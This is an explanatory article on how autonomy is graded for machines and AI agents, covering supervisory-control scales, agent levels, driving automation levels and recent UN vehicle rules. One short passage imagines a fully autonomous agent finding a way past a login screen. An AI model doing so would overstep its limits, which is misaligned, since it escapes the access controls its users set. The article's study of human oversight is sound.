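# Degrees of autonomy in machines, and who decides when a system may adapt on its own

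## Automatic, autonomous and adaptive machines

In the usual engineering sense, an autonomous machine chooses at least some of its actions without a person directing each one. Warehouse vehicles, driverless taxis, crewless ships, some insulin pumps and AI agents (software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through tools) all fit this description to some extent. They differ in how much they may decide or do alone. Engineers and regulators grade this on various scales, and a grade on a stated scale is called a level of autonomy. Many of these machines can also change their own behaviour while in use, which raises the separate question of who must agree before such a change takes effect.

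### Fixed rules, choices and changed rules

An automatic machine follows fixed rules. An airbag, for example, inflates when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. Nobody approves the inflation, but that doesn't make the airbag autonomous. An autonomous machine has to choose among options. *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from the Bavarian research institute bidt, explains that so many situations may arise on the way to such a machine's goal that programmers cannot specify in advance what it should do in each.

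There is no sharp border between automation and autonomy. Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, calls a system automated if engineers can say for sure how it will behave in a given situation, and autonomous if they cannot. The result depends on what the engineers know as well as on the machine, since a long enough program of fixed rules can surprise the people who wrote it. European law sets a low threshold for autonomy. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system has "some degree of independence" if it produces an output that no person controlled by hand or specified exactly. Software that only executes rules written by people falls outside the EU's AI Act because it does not infer how to produce its outputs, rather than because it lacks autonomy.

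An adaptive machine changes how it chooses. The practical test is whether it responds differently to the same input at a later time. A vehicle that swerves round a dropped box has adjusted to its surroundings, but it has adapted only if its rule for swerving has changed, for example if it has learned from a hundred boxes and now swerves earlier. For this reason, the European Commission treats autonomy and adaptiveness as related but distinct dimensions, and the OECD's definition of an AI system also lists the two side by side. A driverless car with fixed software is autonomous but does not adapt, while a thermostat that learns a household's habits adapts but decides only when to switch the heating on.

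Self-adaptation is a change in a system's behaviour, structure or rules that the system selects and carries out itself, usually through a repeated cycle of monitoring, analysing, planning and executing. In human-authorised adaptation, the change takes effect only after an authorised person approves it. The difference matters most for testing, because tests of the old behaviour do not cover the new one. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal from the robotics company Wybe Labs for governing robots at work, grades learning separately from autonomy, then limits a robot's autonomy according to how it learns. On its autonomy scale from A0 to A5, a robot with frozen software may operate at up to A4. A robot that learns on site is limited to A3, and one that learns from a whole fleet is limited to A2 unless each site controls the updates it accepts.

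### Whose goals

Engineers who call a machine autonomous nearly always mean that it chooses how to reach a goal somebody else has set. *Autonomy*, by a research group at Die Junge Akademie, a German academy for younger scholars, describes "intelligent" objects in this way. It says they process information, make decisions and prompt their implementation. To do so, they need to know what alternatives a situation offers, evaluate them, and settle on the one that best serves their goals. The group calls these goals heteronomous, meaning that they come from outside.

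Philosophers use "autonomy" to mean self-government. In *Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018), the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies describes it as the capacity of persons to legislate for themselves, including the freedom to choose their own goals in life. Gransche (2024), in *Normgiving Technology?*, adds that this freedom is a right to choose, recognise or reject norms, and that it always depends on other people who are likewise autonomous. What makes a choice one's own is disputed, and Die Junge Akademie names two positions. In the Kantian position, we determine ourselves when we act fully rationally. In the Humean position, we do so when we act on our own, perhaps deepest, desires. A warehouse operator can leave this dispute open, because it is the operator who decides that the vehicle must bring pallets to the dock by four o'clock.

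ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI vocabulary, reserves "autonomous" for a system that can change its intended domain of use or its goal without outside intervention. Few products on sale would meet this definition, and few buyers would want a product that did. As bidt notes, the definition contradicts others used in engineering, including one from the US standards institute NIST, under which an unmanned system pursues goals that its operator or another system has assigned.

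Logistics engineers have a more useful definition for machines that work inside a larger organisation. *Autonomous Systems in Intralogistics* (Fottner, Clauer and colleagues, 2021) adopts it from earlier work on production. The degree of autonomy of a subsystem depends on the freedom of action that the level above grants it, and on its ability to use that freedom. In the paper's example, a fleet of automated guided vehicles, each vehicle may steer freely round obstacles, which puts it at stage 4 on a scale of 0 to 5. But a central computer assigns the transport orders, so at that level of the work the system is only at stage 2.

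### Capability and permission

That definition combines capability, which is what a system is able to do, with permission, which is what it is allowed to do without asking. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, find both senses in everyday speech, where "autonomous" can describe a person who can live independently or a region free from outside control. They call the first sense self-sufficiency and the second self-directedness, and they describe what goes wrong when the two don't match. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more alone than NASA let them do. Failure would have cost too much, so a large team of engineers managed them in detail. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, is letting a machine act freely in a situation beyond its abilities.

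Offices routinely separate capability from permission. An employee may be able to sign a contract and still need a manager's approval. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil apply the same distinction to AI agents in two steps. Reviewers first assess what the agent can do, which sets a ceiling on its autonomy. They then ask how much harm an error could cause, whether anyone could reverse it and who would answer for it, and they choose a permitted level at or below the ceiling. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) makes the same separation from the designer's side. It holds the underlying model and the user's request constant and varies only how far the agent involves the user.

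An agent may have permission to take part in an action but not to complete it alone. A company might let an agent prepare refunds but require a clerk to release each one. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) includes this distinction in its rules.

Eide and Holt propose that each permission cover one robot, one class of task and one site, so a robot allowed to work alone in a warehouse may not be allowed to do so in a care home. In their example, a resident tells a care robot to fetch some insulin. Even if the robot is physically able to do this, it should recognise that medication is outside its permission, decline, alert the nursing staff and record the exchange.

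They go too far, though, when they say capability is the same at both sites. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that self-sufficiency always depends on the situation: a thermostat that runs a house well was never designed for an Antarctic winter. A robot that has steered past ten thousand pallets has not shown that it can steer past a confused resident with a walking frame. Capability therefore needs its own statement of the operating domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to work. The insulin example still holds, because there the robot could do the task but should not. In practice, evaluators often confuse autonomy with capability. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, most evaluations of an agent's autonomy rely on tests of its capability.

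### In, on and out of the loop

A common shorthand describes where a person stands in the cycle by which a machine senses, decides and acts. Thomas Christian Bächle defines the three positions in *The age of machine autonomy?* (2023), an essay for HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society. A person in the loop directly controls the machine at the moment an action starts. A person on the loop can prevent or abort the machine's actions. When people are out of the loop, the machine no longer needs their control, although somebody usually still monitors it.

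The shorthand describes a relation between person and machine, and it can suggest more control than the person has. Somebody on the loop of a vehicle that brakes within a third of a second has no real chance to prevent the braking. Nor can anyone intervene sensibly if the machine gives no sign of what it is doing or will do next, a fault for which Bradshaw and colleagues borrow the phrase "strong silent automation". The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies raised the possibility that people might serve as "moral crumple zones", placed beside a machine only to absorb the liability. A person's position can also differ between functions of the same machine, so the statement "there is a human in the loop" is incomplete unless it specifies which action the human controls.

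### A warehouse vehicle

In an invented example, a driverless vehicle carries pallets from the racks of a large warehouse to its loading dock. The company that runs the warehouse is the vehicle's principal, the organisation on whose behalf it acts, and the company's central computer sends it orders. One morning the vehicle does three things that illustrate these distinctions.

When a machine finds an aisle blocked and takes another route, it is choosing among options, not adapting, because its map and its rule for comparing routes are the same as yesterday.

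Later the machine adjusts its own braking rule. Its records show that it regularly stops with half a metre to spare, so it starts braking 2.5 metres from an obstacle instead of 3. It now responds differently to the same obstacle at the same speed.

At a crossing, the warehouse vehicle meets one that belongs to a haulage contractor, and the two exchange offers over right of way. The contractor's vehicle goes first because it has a lorry waiting, and in return the warehouse vehicle gets priority at the next two crossings. This is a collective decision because it comes from both vehicles' inputs and binds them both.

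| Act | What changes | Question of authority |
|---|---|---|
| Rerouting | The action | Which options has the principal opened to the vehicle? |
| Retuning the brakes | The rule behind later actions | Who may alter a rule that others have tested and rely on? |
| Bargaining over right of way | The obligations of two parties | Who may commit each principal, and who sets the terms of the bargain? |

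The warehouse company can take sole responsibility for the rerouting. It marks the aisles where people work on foot as closed and lets the vehicle choose its route through the others without human involvement. If the vehicle picks a slow route, the company loses a few minutes.

Permission to reroute does not give the vehicle permission to change how it brakes. The 3-metre rule may have come from the manufacturer, a safety officer may have approved the site based on it, and the people who walk the aisles have learned to expect it. The spare half metre may also have been deliberate, to allow for a wet floor or an unusually heavy load that has not yet appeared in the records. The vehicle may well be able to compute a better rule, but that does not settle whether it is permitted to adopt the rule or only to propose it to the safety officer.

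When vehicles bargain with each other, authority over one of them is no longer enough. The warehouse company can tell its own vehicle what to offer, but it cannot commit the contractor to a deal, and neither company has consulted the driver of a third vehicle, who now waits longer at the crossing. Someone must decide in advance what the vehicles may trade and whom the outcome binds.

### The dispute over the word "autonomous"

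Many people who build or study self-driving vehicles would refuse to call them autonomous. SAE International, which defined the most widely used levels of driving automation, discourages the term in its standard J3016. Nicols, who works on vehicle automation, told the magazine Mobility Engineering Technology that the term could suggest "almost like a self-governance". A car that governed itself could be told to drive to work and go to the beach instead. Lodwich (2016), in *Differences between Industrial Models of Autonomy and Systemic Models of Autonomy*, observed a trend towards using the label "automatic" for projects once sold as autonomous.

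The more serious complaint is that calling a machine autonomous can misplace blame. The TAS Functionality Node's *Hasta la vista baby* summarises an argument by Helen Smith, Kerstin Eder and Jonathan Ives that the robot in the *Terminator* films adapts impressively but is not autonomous, because another agent set its goals and limits. They argue that calling it autonomous would treat it as a moral agent that can answer for bad decisions, when nobody can fine or jail a computer. They want language that keeps responsibility with the people who design, develop and operate the system.

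Fernández Llorca (2021), in *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles*, answers the beach joke by dividing driving into a strategic part (whether, when and where to go), a tactical part (manoeuvres in traffic) and an operational part (steering and braking). SAE's levels grade only the last two. A car can be fully autonomous in both and still drive to work when its user tells it to. Even where software picks the destination, it does so for purposes the user has defined. He adds that "automated" is no clearer than "autonomous", since the word alone does not indicate how much the system does. Bächle's essay for HIIG defends "autonomous" on more practical grounds. People immediately know, or think they know, what it means, so engineers, officials and the public can at least begin a conversation with it.

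A label for a machine's level of autonomy can mislead people who think they know what it means, so it should be given with the scale and the task. Three frameworks from the second half of 2026 each have a level called A2, but the label alone doesn't tell a buyer whether the machine can act or only advise. In Zheng and colleagues' framework, an A2 agent only gives advice, and people carry out every action. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* allows an A2 agent to take a consequential action once it has the required approval. In Eide and Holt's proposal, an A2 robot performs its task under supervision.

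When both are named, the word is precise enough to be useful. A safety officer can check the sentence "The vehicle chooses its own route in the aisles closed to pedestrians, and it may propose but not adopt a new braking rule." The complaint about blame remains, because a precise description of what a machine may do can still leave out who allowed it. Bradshaw and colleagues observe that only people decide how to delegate authority to machines and only people answer for the consequences, so the description also needs the name and signature of the person who authorized it.

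## Scales that divide a task between person and machine

The oldest scale still in common use came out of work on undersea robots. In the 1970s human divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and a crewed submersible needed an expensive pressure hull. A remotely controlled vehicle avoided both problems, but its operator had to see through murky water and work with a clumsy mechanical hand. Nobody could yet build a robot to do the job alone. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied the arrangements between remote control and full autonomy, where a computer does part of the work and a person supervises it, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*.

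One manipulator of the period, at MIT, let its operator record a routine for taking a nut off a bolt: grip the nut, turn it half a circle, pull, and turn again if the nut still resists. A single button then ran the routine, and the operator could take back control at any moment by pulling on the control stick. It makes little sense to classify such a machine as simply automated or not. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, most people at the time thought of automation that way, and Sheridan and Verplank proposed their levels to counter the habit.

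### Ten levels

The original table of levels filled three pages. Later writers usually cut it to ten lines, roughly as follows.

| Level | What the machine does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses one and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses one and acts |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Follows the advice or ignores it |
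| 5 | Acts on its recommendation once the person agrees | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Announces an action, then takes it unless stopped | Can veto in time |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Reads the report |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if its own rules call for it | Hears what the machine selects |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | Nothing |

Up to level 4 the machine only suggests actions, and a person must carry them out. Level 5 is the first level at which the machine acts, and it is an approval point, where the machine waits until a person allows it to continue. At level 6 the person can only veto the action. This difference matters most when the operator doesn't respond, because the machine then waits at level 5 but acts at level 6. From level 7 upwards the person learns of the action afterwards, if at all.

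### Four functions

The ten lines deal almost entirely with deciding and acting, and leave out how the machine detects that there is something to decide. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore split the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Each function is graded separately, from fully manual to fully automatic. For example, an airport scanner that highlights suspicious shapes does most of the gathering and analysis, while an officer decides whether to open the bag and, if so, opens it.

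The model is meant to help designers decide what to automate, and how far. Automation changes the work of the people who remain and can give them new things to coordinate. A designer should therefore look first at how each choice would affect human performance, then at how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

The hypothetical warehouse vehicle gets quite different grades for going around a blocked aisle and for changing its braking distance. It may propose a new braking distance but not adopt it.

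| Function | Going round a blocked aisle | Changing the braking distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High: scanners sweep the aisle constantly | High: the vehicle logs every stop |
| Analysing it | High: software detects the blockage and compares routes | High: software calculates that 2.5 metres would be enough |
| Deciding | High: the vehicle picks a route and reports it (level 7) | Low: the vehicle recommends a figure (level 4) |
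| Acting | High: the vehicle drives the route | Low: a technician enters the figure once the safety officer agrees |

A single rating for this vehicle has to be either 7 or 4. Their average, 5.5, would be misleading because at levels 5 and 6 a person approves or can veto each action before it happens, and the vehicle was not built to work that way.

The last column also shows a weakness that a single grade for deciding would not show. The safety officer decides about the brakes using records that the vehicle gathered and analysed. If those records cover only dry floors, the officer may not know to ask about wet ones. A low grade for deciding protects people only to the extent that somebody can check the gathering and analysis.

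### One request, five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* grades the whole working relationship between user and agent by the role it leaves to the user. Grading each action would be tedious, since an agent may take hundreds of them to answer one request. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers let it operate without the user's involvement. From L1 to L5, the user's role is operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

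Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels with the same request, from a user who wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022. At every level, the agent can browse the web, click through programs, run code and write documents on the user's computer.

At L1, the user is the operator and does the planning. The agent suggests search terms when the user opens a browser, summarizes a report the user has found when they press a button, and offers to complete lines of code when they chart data in a code editor. It may make suggestions unprompted, but it acts on them only after the user agrees.

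At L2, the user is a collaborator who gets a draft plan and edits it directly. In the example, the user gives the agent the reports to read and handles the hypotheses and data analysis. The two work in parallel and put their findings in a shared document, where the user can change anything the agent has written. If the agent starts citing papers that don't exist, the user can take over its part of the work.

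At L3 the agent runs the project and the user becomes a consultant. The agent proposes a broad literature review, some closer reading, a set of research questions and a search for data to answer them. The user wants to see the questions before the search begins, so the agent removes the search from its plan. As it works, it asks which topics deserve more attention and whether its references look reliable. The user can comment, pause the work and ask for changes, but may not be able to take over or edit the text.

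At L4, the user is an approver who sees the agent's plan but is not invited to discuss it. Before the work starts, the user can list the actions that need approval. The agent then chooses the data and methods, and returns to the user only when it is stuck or reaches an action that needs approval. At the end, it proposes a casual report in bullet points and asks for a yes or no, whereas an L3 agent might have asked what the report should achieve.

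At L5 the agent delivers a finished report with code and figures. The user can only read a log of its activity and press an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues doubt that this much autonomy is worth the risk in most cases. They make exceptions for work in a closed environment, and for tasks so complicated that a user who stepped in would make the result worse.

Agents at different levels respond differently to an article behind a login screen. An L2 agent reports the problem, and the user decides to skip the article. An L3 agent asks for help if only the user has the password. An L4 agent also asks for the password, but it skips the article if it doesn't get one. An L5 agent keeps trying until it solves the problem or finds a way to avoid it. This is harmless if the agent reads a different article, but it could be harmful if the agent looks for a way past the login.

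The approver has less power here than the consultant, because the agent has made nearly all the choices before it asks for approval. The role names can suggest the opposite, since in most offices the person who approves a document has more power than a consultant who comments on it. An L4 agent also works at more than one of Sheridan and Verplank's levels in a single job. It waits for consent to use a password (level 5), then chooses a dataset without asking (level 7 or higher).

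The user doesn't have to be a person, because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. In one of their examples, someone asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot passes it to a specialised medical agent, which makes the chatbot the agent's user. If the medical agent runs at L3, it may consult the chatbot at every stage without involving a person, so a buyer who sees "L3" on a product should ask who or what the system consults.

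### Capability

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Levels of AGI* (2023), tie autonomy more closely to capability. They grade AI systems by how well they perform compared with people, and separately list the roles a system may play: tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. Better performance makes the later roles possible. Their "consultant" is an AI system that advises a person, whereas in Feng and colleagues' scale the consultant is a person whom the agent asks for advice.

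Feng and colleagues object to the suggestion in earlier frameworks that powerful capabilities matter mainly at the higher levels of autonomy. They argue that a very capable agent can be just as useful when it has to check with its user every few minutes, and that a fairly weak one can run alone if its task is simple and well defined. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Morris and colleagues also hold that people need not choose the highest level a system's capability would allow. Both papers are compatible with the upper limit on autonomy that Zheng and colleagues derive from capability, though Feng and colleagues add that this limit depends on the task.

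However, their proposal for measuring an agent's level still depends on its capability. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of test tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as L5. If it fails, a user gives it approvals and rejections in the next round, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level.

This works for a capable agent whose designers make it stop and ask, because it will stall in the first round. It goes wrong for a bad agent that never asks anyone anything. Such an agent would need a great deal of help to pass and would come out at L1 or L2, although its designers had let it act entirely alone. The test measures how much help an agent needs. The definition was about how much involvement the designers require, and a careless product is exactly the kind where the two differ. (Feng and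 colleagues also want an outside body to certify the highest level at which an agent may run, which makes the error more than academic.)

### What the agent can reach

Who approves an agent's actions is a separate question from what the agent can do. Feng and colleagues call the latter "agency", the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which in practice depends on the agent's tools. An agent that has only a calculator but works through thousands of sums unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency. The reverse is true of an agent that has dozens of tools but asks its user before using any of them.

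Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, turn agency into a scale of its own. They work at fortiss, a research institute in Munich, and write mainly about public offices, where an agent might handle permits or case files. They keep Feng and colleagues' levels for autonomy, with one change, and add five for agency:

1. The agent works only with the text it receives.
2. It can also use safe local tools, such as a program that finds missing fields in a form.
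3. It can read outside sources, such as a database of court decisions, but cannot change them.
4. It can make outside changes that are cheap to undo, such as adding a pending note to a case file.
5. It can make changes that are costly to undo, such as a payment or a final submission to a court.

This differs from both capability and autonomy. A model may be able to write a court filing but have no tool for submitting it. The distinction also treats reversibility as a property of the action itself, since a manager's approval of a payment does not help recover the money.

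Safin and Balta use two scales, which lets them distinguish combinations that would look alike on one. Their "supertool" can update official records and send formal notices, but a clerk triggers every step. Their "autonomous monitor" reads new legislation all day and posts summaries to an internal page without anyone's approval. They consider both workable under strict rules, but are much more doubtful about an agent that handles a whole procurement alone and writes to the official record at each step.

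They reason that the two scales trade off against each other. The more autonomy an agent has, the fewer chances a person has to correct its errors, so its reach should extend only to what it can handle reliably without correction. An office can therefore give an agent more autonomy if it also takes away tools or has the agent write to a draft that takes effect later. Safin and Balta draw this trade-off as a set of curves, but the curves are a sketch not based on measurements, and they include no rule for how much reach to give up for each step in autonomy.

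The agency scale also has a flaw. Safin and Balta call its levels cumulative, with each one typically including those below, but a payroll agent may be able to make payments (level 5) without having access to the outside sources that define level 3. Such an agent can't look anything up before it pays, which arguably makes it more dangerous than an agent with both abilities. Access to sources can also lead to harm, since an official may act on a summary that gets the law wrong.

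Their change to the autonomy scale is easy to miss. In their version, the observer at L5 monitors the agent "and can intervene", whereas in Feng and colleagues' version the observer could read a log and switch the agent off but not steer it. Within about a year, L5 had come to cover two different degrees of control on what is nominally the same scale.

### Unequal steps and unequal dangers

These scales rank ways of dividing a task but do not measure how far apart they are. In Sheridan and Verplank's list, moving from level 3 to level 4 reduces the machine's suggestions from a few to one. Level 5 lets the machine act if a person approves, and level 6 lets it act unless the person objects. Reporting that a robot has moved up two levels therefore reveals very little about how much control the company gave up.

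A higher level on the scale does not always mean less control for the operator. In the 1978 wording, a machine at level 6 tells the person in plenty of time to stop it. The version that Parasuraman and colleagues used allows only a restricted time for the veto. Suppose one warehouse machine gives the operator half a second to veto a pallet move, while another moves the pallet, reports it at once and puts it back on request. The second machine has the higher level, but its operator has more control.

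Two systems at the same level of autonomy can pose very different dangers. A monitor that summarises legislation and an agent that files procurement contracts are both at L5. Systems at different levels can also be about equally dangerous. Feng and colleagues imagine an L5 agent that passes a test of earning money on its own and an L4 agent that fails it because it has to stop for an approval. A safety assessment might rate the L5 agent as more dangerous, but if the L4 agent needs only one click from a user, their risks are about the same.

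Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, pairs five levels of autonomy for security software with five questions about each action: how serious its consequences are, whether anyone can reverse it, how quickly it must happen, whether anyone can check the result, and whether an attacker may be trying to manipulate it.

His main example of successful autonomy is the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, whose rules forbade any human help. The competing systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted, and produced accepted patches for 68 per cent of those. They also found eighteen real flaws that were previously unknown. A blanket rule against the highest level of autonomy would have prevented all of this. But a bad patch on a live network could take a hospital's records offline, which can't happen in a contest, so the same software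 at the same level would need a fresh assessment before anyone used it on such a network.

### The case against levels, and a reply

In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a Defense Science Board task force of outside advisers reviewed many studies of levels of autonomy that the US Department of Defense had paid for. It concluded that the studies were "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process" and did harm. According to the task force, they drew designers' attention to the computer instead of how the computer and its operator work together, implied that machine intelligence comes in discrete steps, and encouraged the belief that a vehicle can operate at one level for an entire mission.

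Military drones of the time illustrate the last objection. They could take off and land automatically, follow a planned route, and return to base if they lost the radio link, while a crew could still direct the cameras and decide about weapons. On the ten-level scale, the return to base ranks near the top because nobody can approve or veto it with the link down, while weapons decisions rank near the bottom. No single level describes the whole aircraft, and an average would mislead a crew that needs to know what it must do in the next minute.

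Instead of using levels, the task force wanted designers to write down which mental tasks belong to the person and which to the computer, for each phase of a mission and each rank in the chain of command. Designers should also state what each choice gives up. In briefing slides, the Defense Science Board reduced this advice to an instruction to abandon efforts to define levels. In the warehouse, the task force's approach would require separate entries for the vehicle, the central computer and the shift manager, and different ones for a quiet night and for the half hour when two shifts of workers cross the floor. The resulting table would describe the system better than any single number, but it would be large and somebody would have to keep it up to date.

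*Modeling Human–System Interaction* notes the complaint that Sheridan and Verplank's list of levels gives designers no guidance, and replies that the original paper was not meant to provide any. This defends Sheridan and Verplank better than it defends the many people who later used the list for design. A stronger defense of levels is that a shared scale makes duties easy to state and lets a supplier, a site manager and an inspector work from the same number. If a contract specifies level 5 for entering an aisle where people walk, the warehouse must have someone available to approve each entry. At level 6 it needs someone watching, with enough time to react. At level 7 it needs someone who reads the reports.

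Official bodies have found levels of automation useful. *Automation* (2003), a chapter in the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors design standard, sets them out from high to low. The scales for cars and ships also use levels to define who must do what.

The Defense Science Board's objections matter little when levels are used this way, as long as each level applies to a named action under stated conditions. A contract can set entry to a pedestrian aisle at level 5 and the choice of route at level 7 without assigning a level to the vehicle as a whole. The objections apply more strongly to the AI agent scales, which usually attach one label to an entire product.

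Even there, a label may be better than what users have now. *Defining AI Agents* describes a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which people using AI agents were unsure of their role, and some misunderstood when they needed to take over. It would have helped to tell them that they were approvers and that the agent would stop and wait for them. Some participants also hesitated to give an instruction because they could not tell how far the agent would go with it. To judge that, they would have needed to know which tools it had and which of its actions they could undo.

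## Scales for driving and shipping that say who takes over

SAE International's standard J3016 grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. The level depends on who, according to the manufacturer, steers and controls the speed, who watches the road and responds to what happens there, and who acts as the fallback when the system fails or leaves its operating domain.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Operating domain |
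|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | None |
| 1 | Driver and system share them | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person, when asked | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

The answers to all three questions are the same for levels 4 and 5, which differ only in the operating domain. A robotaxi that doesn't operate in heavy snow is at level 4, however well it drives in clear weather.

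J3016 gives a level to a feature while it is switched on, so one car can be at level 3 on the motorway and level 2 in town. This avoids part of the Defense Science Board's complaint about giving a whole vehicle one level for a whole mission. J3016 grades duties and permission more than capability, because the level also reflects how the manufacturer designed the feature to be used. A level 2 system that hardly ever makes a mistake is still at level 2 if its design relies on a driver to supervise it.

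### From level 2 to level 3

A level 2 car can keep its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead for hours, but the driver has to notice when it makes a mistake. The car may give no warning, because a system that misses a stopped lorry doesn't detect its own error.

At level 3 the system has to detect that it is failing or about to leave its operating domain, prompt the person to take over, and keep driving long enough for them to do so. Until prompted, the person, whom J3016 calls a "fallback-ready user", may look away from the road but may not sleep or climb into the back seat. They must also respond to an obvious mechanical fault, such as a broken suspension, even if the system doesn't prompt them.

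The person taking over may have been reading emails for half an hour. They get control just when the machine can no longer handle the situation, and they have to work out what is happening before they can respond usefully. Several experiments, mostly in driving simulators, have measured how long this takes.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies and found that drivers took an average of about 2.7 seconds to take over from the automation. They took longer if they were holding a phone or tablet, and less time if the situation was urgent. Their times also varied more in the conditions where they were slower on average.

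A car should allow more than the average time for a driver to take back control, because some drivers will be slower. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people to take back control on a simulated motorway at 70 miles an hour, with no emergency. The fastest took about 2 seconds and the slowest about 26, long enough for the car to travel about 800 metres. Some of that delay was probably by choice, since drivers could finish what they were doing without risk.

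A driver can also take the wheel quickly without being ready to drive, because they may not yet know what is in the next lane. In *Take over!*, Gold and colleagues (2013) warned drivers either 5 or 7 seconds before they reached an obstacle. Those with less time reacted sooner but made worse decisions.

Under UN Regulation No. 157, which has covered automated lane keeping since 2021, a car may begin a controlled stop if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. That is well above the average takeover time Zhang and colleagues found, though too short for the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's study. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation now permits, the car covers about 360 metres in 10 seconds.

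The controlled stop also makes levels 3 and 4 harder to tell apart. The scale defines the fallback at level 3 as a person, but this regulation also requires the car to have its own fallback in case that person has fainted. The car still differs from a level 4 car because it is designed on the assumption that somebody will usually take over.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in general. It voted twice on the same rules because its members belong to two treaties. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement took part in one vote, and all that voted were in favour. A manufacturer that gets approval in one of those countries can sell the car in the others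 without further checks.

Thirteen countries, including the United States, China and Canada, added the rules to a 1998 agreement that has no such mutual recognition. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator, explains that each of these countries then starts its own process for adopting some or all of the text. A country that decides it can't do so must give the reason in writing.

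Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put the date roughly a month after the vote, while the secretary of the working party that drafted the rules told AFP to expect January 2027. The later date fits the binding version of the rules, since the 1958 agreement gives governments six months to object.

The rules contain few fixed tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained during the forum's March discussion that the draft relied more on a safety case, a safety management system and monitoring of cars in service.

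Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its motorway system always hands control to the driver in time before an exit. The argument must show that the car knows where the exit is, even if roadworks have moved it, that the driver will notice the request to take over, and that the car can stop safely if the driver doesn't. Each step needs its own evidence from simulation, test tracks or real roads. An assessor who learns that only alert young volunteers took part in the handover trials can reject the claim, even if the car passed every test.

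The safety management system concerns the company more than the car. Manufacturers must have one that covers the whole life of the driving system, and auditors must check it. An auditor might ask who can stop a release, or what happened to the last hazard a test driver reported.

After the sale, manufacturers must monitor how their cars perform and report significant safety events to the authorities. Each car must also record safety data. The assumptions in the safety case can then be checked against real use. For example, if the case assumed that nearly every driver responds within ten seconds, the records could show that one in twenty does not, a problem that testing before the sale had missed.

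This approach suits a machine that will meet more situations than anyone can test, but it depends heavily on the assessor. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) quotes the required standard as that of "a competent and careful human driver", which sets no numerical threshold. The manufacturer writes the safety case and holds most of the data. Two national authorities could reasonably disagree about the same case, and under the 1958 agreement the more lenient authority's approval would open the other's market too.

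Numbered levels matter little in these rules, which apply to any system that can perform the whole driving task within its operating domain. Lawyers at Covington, in Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), equate this with SAE level 3 and above. (They also list Regulation No. 157 among the rules for driver assistance, which can't be right, because a car under that regulation monitors the road itself.) In effect the rules divide SAE's scale once, between levels 2 and 3. Above that line, manufacturers have to base their case on what their particular system does and where it operates. Siddartha Khastgir, head of safe autonomy research at Warwick, calls the approach "use-case agnostic" in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026).

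That seems a sensible way to regulate, but drivers still need to know whether they may look away from the road, and they won't learn that from a safety case several hundred pages long.

### Four degrees for ships

From 2018 to 2021, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, reviewed its treaties to find out which rules were written for ships with a crew on board. For this scoping exercise, it sorted ships into four degrees of autonomy.

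| Degree | People on board | Who runs the ship |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crew | The crew, with some automated processes and decision support |
| 2 | Crew who can take over | Operators in another place |
| 3 | None | Operators in another place |
| 4 | Not specified | The ship's own system |

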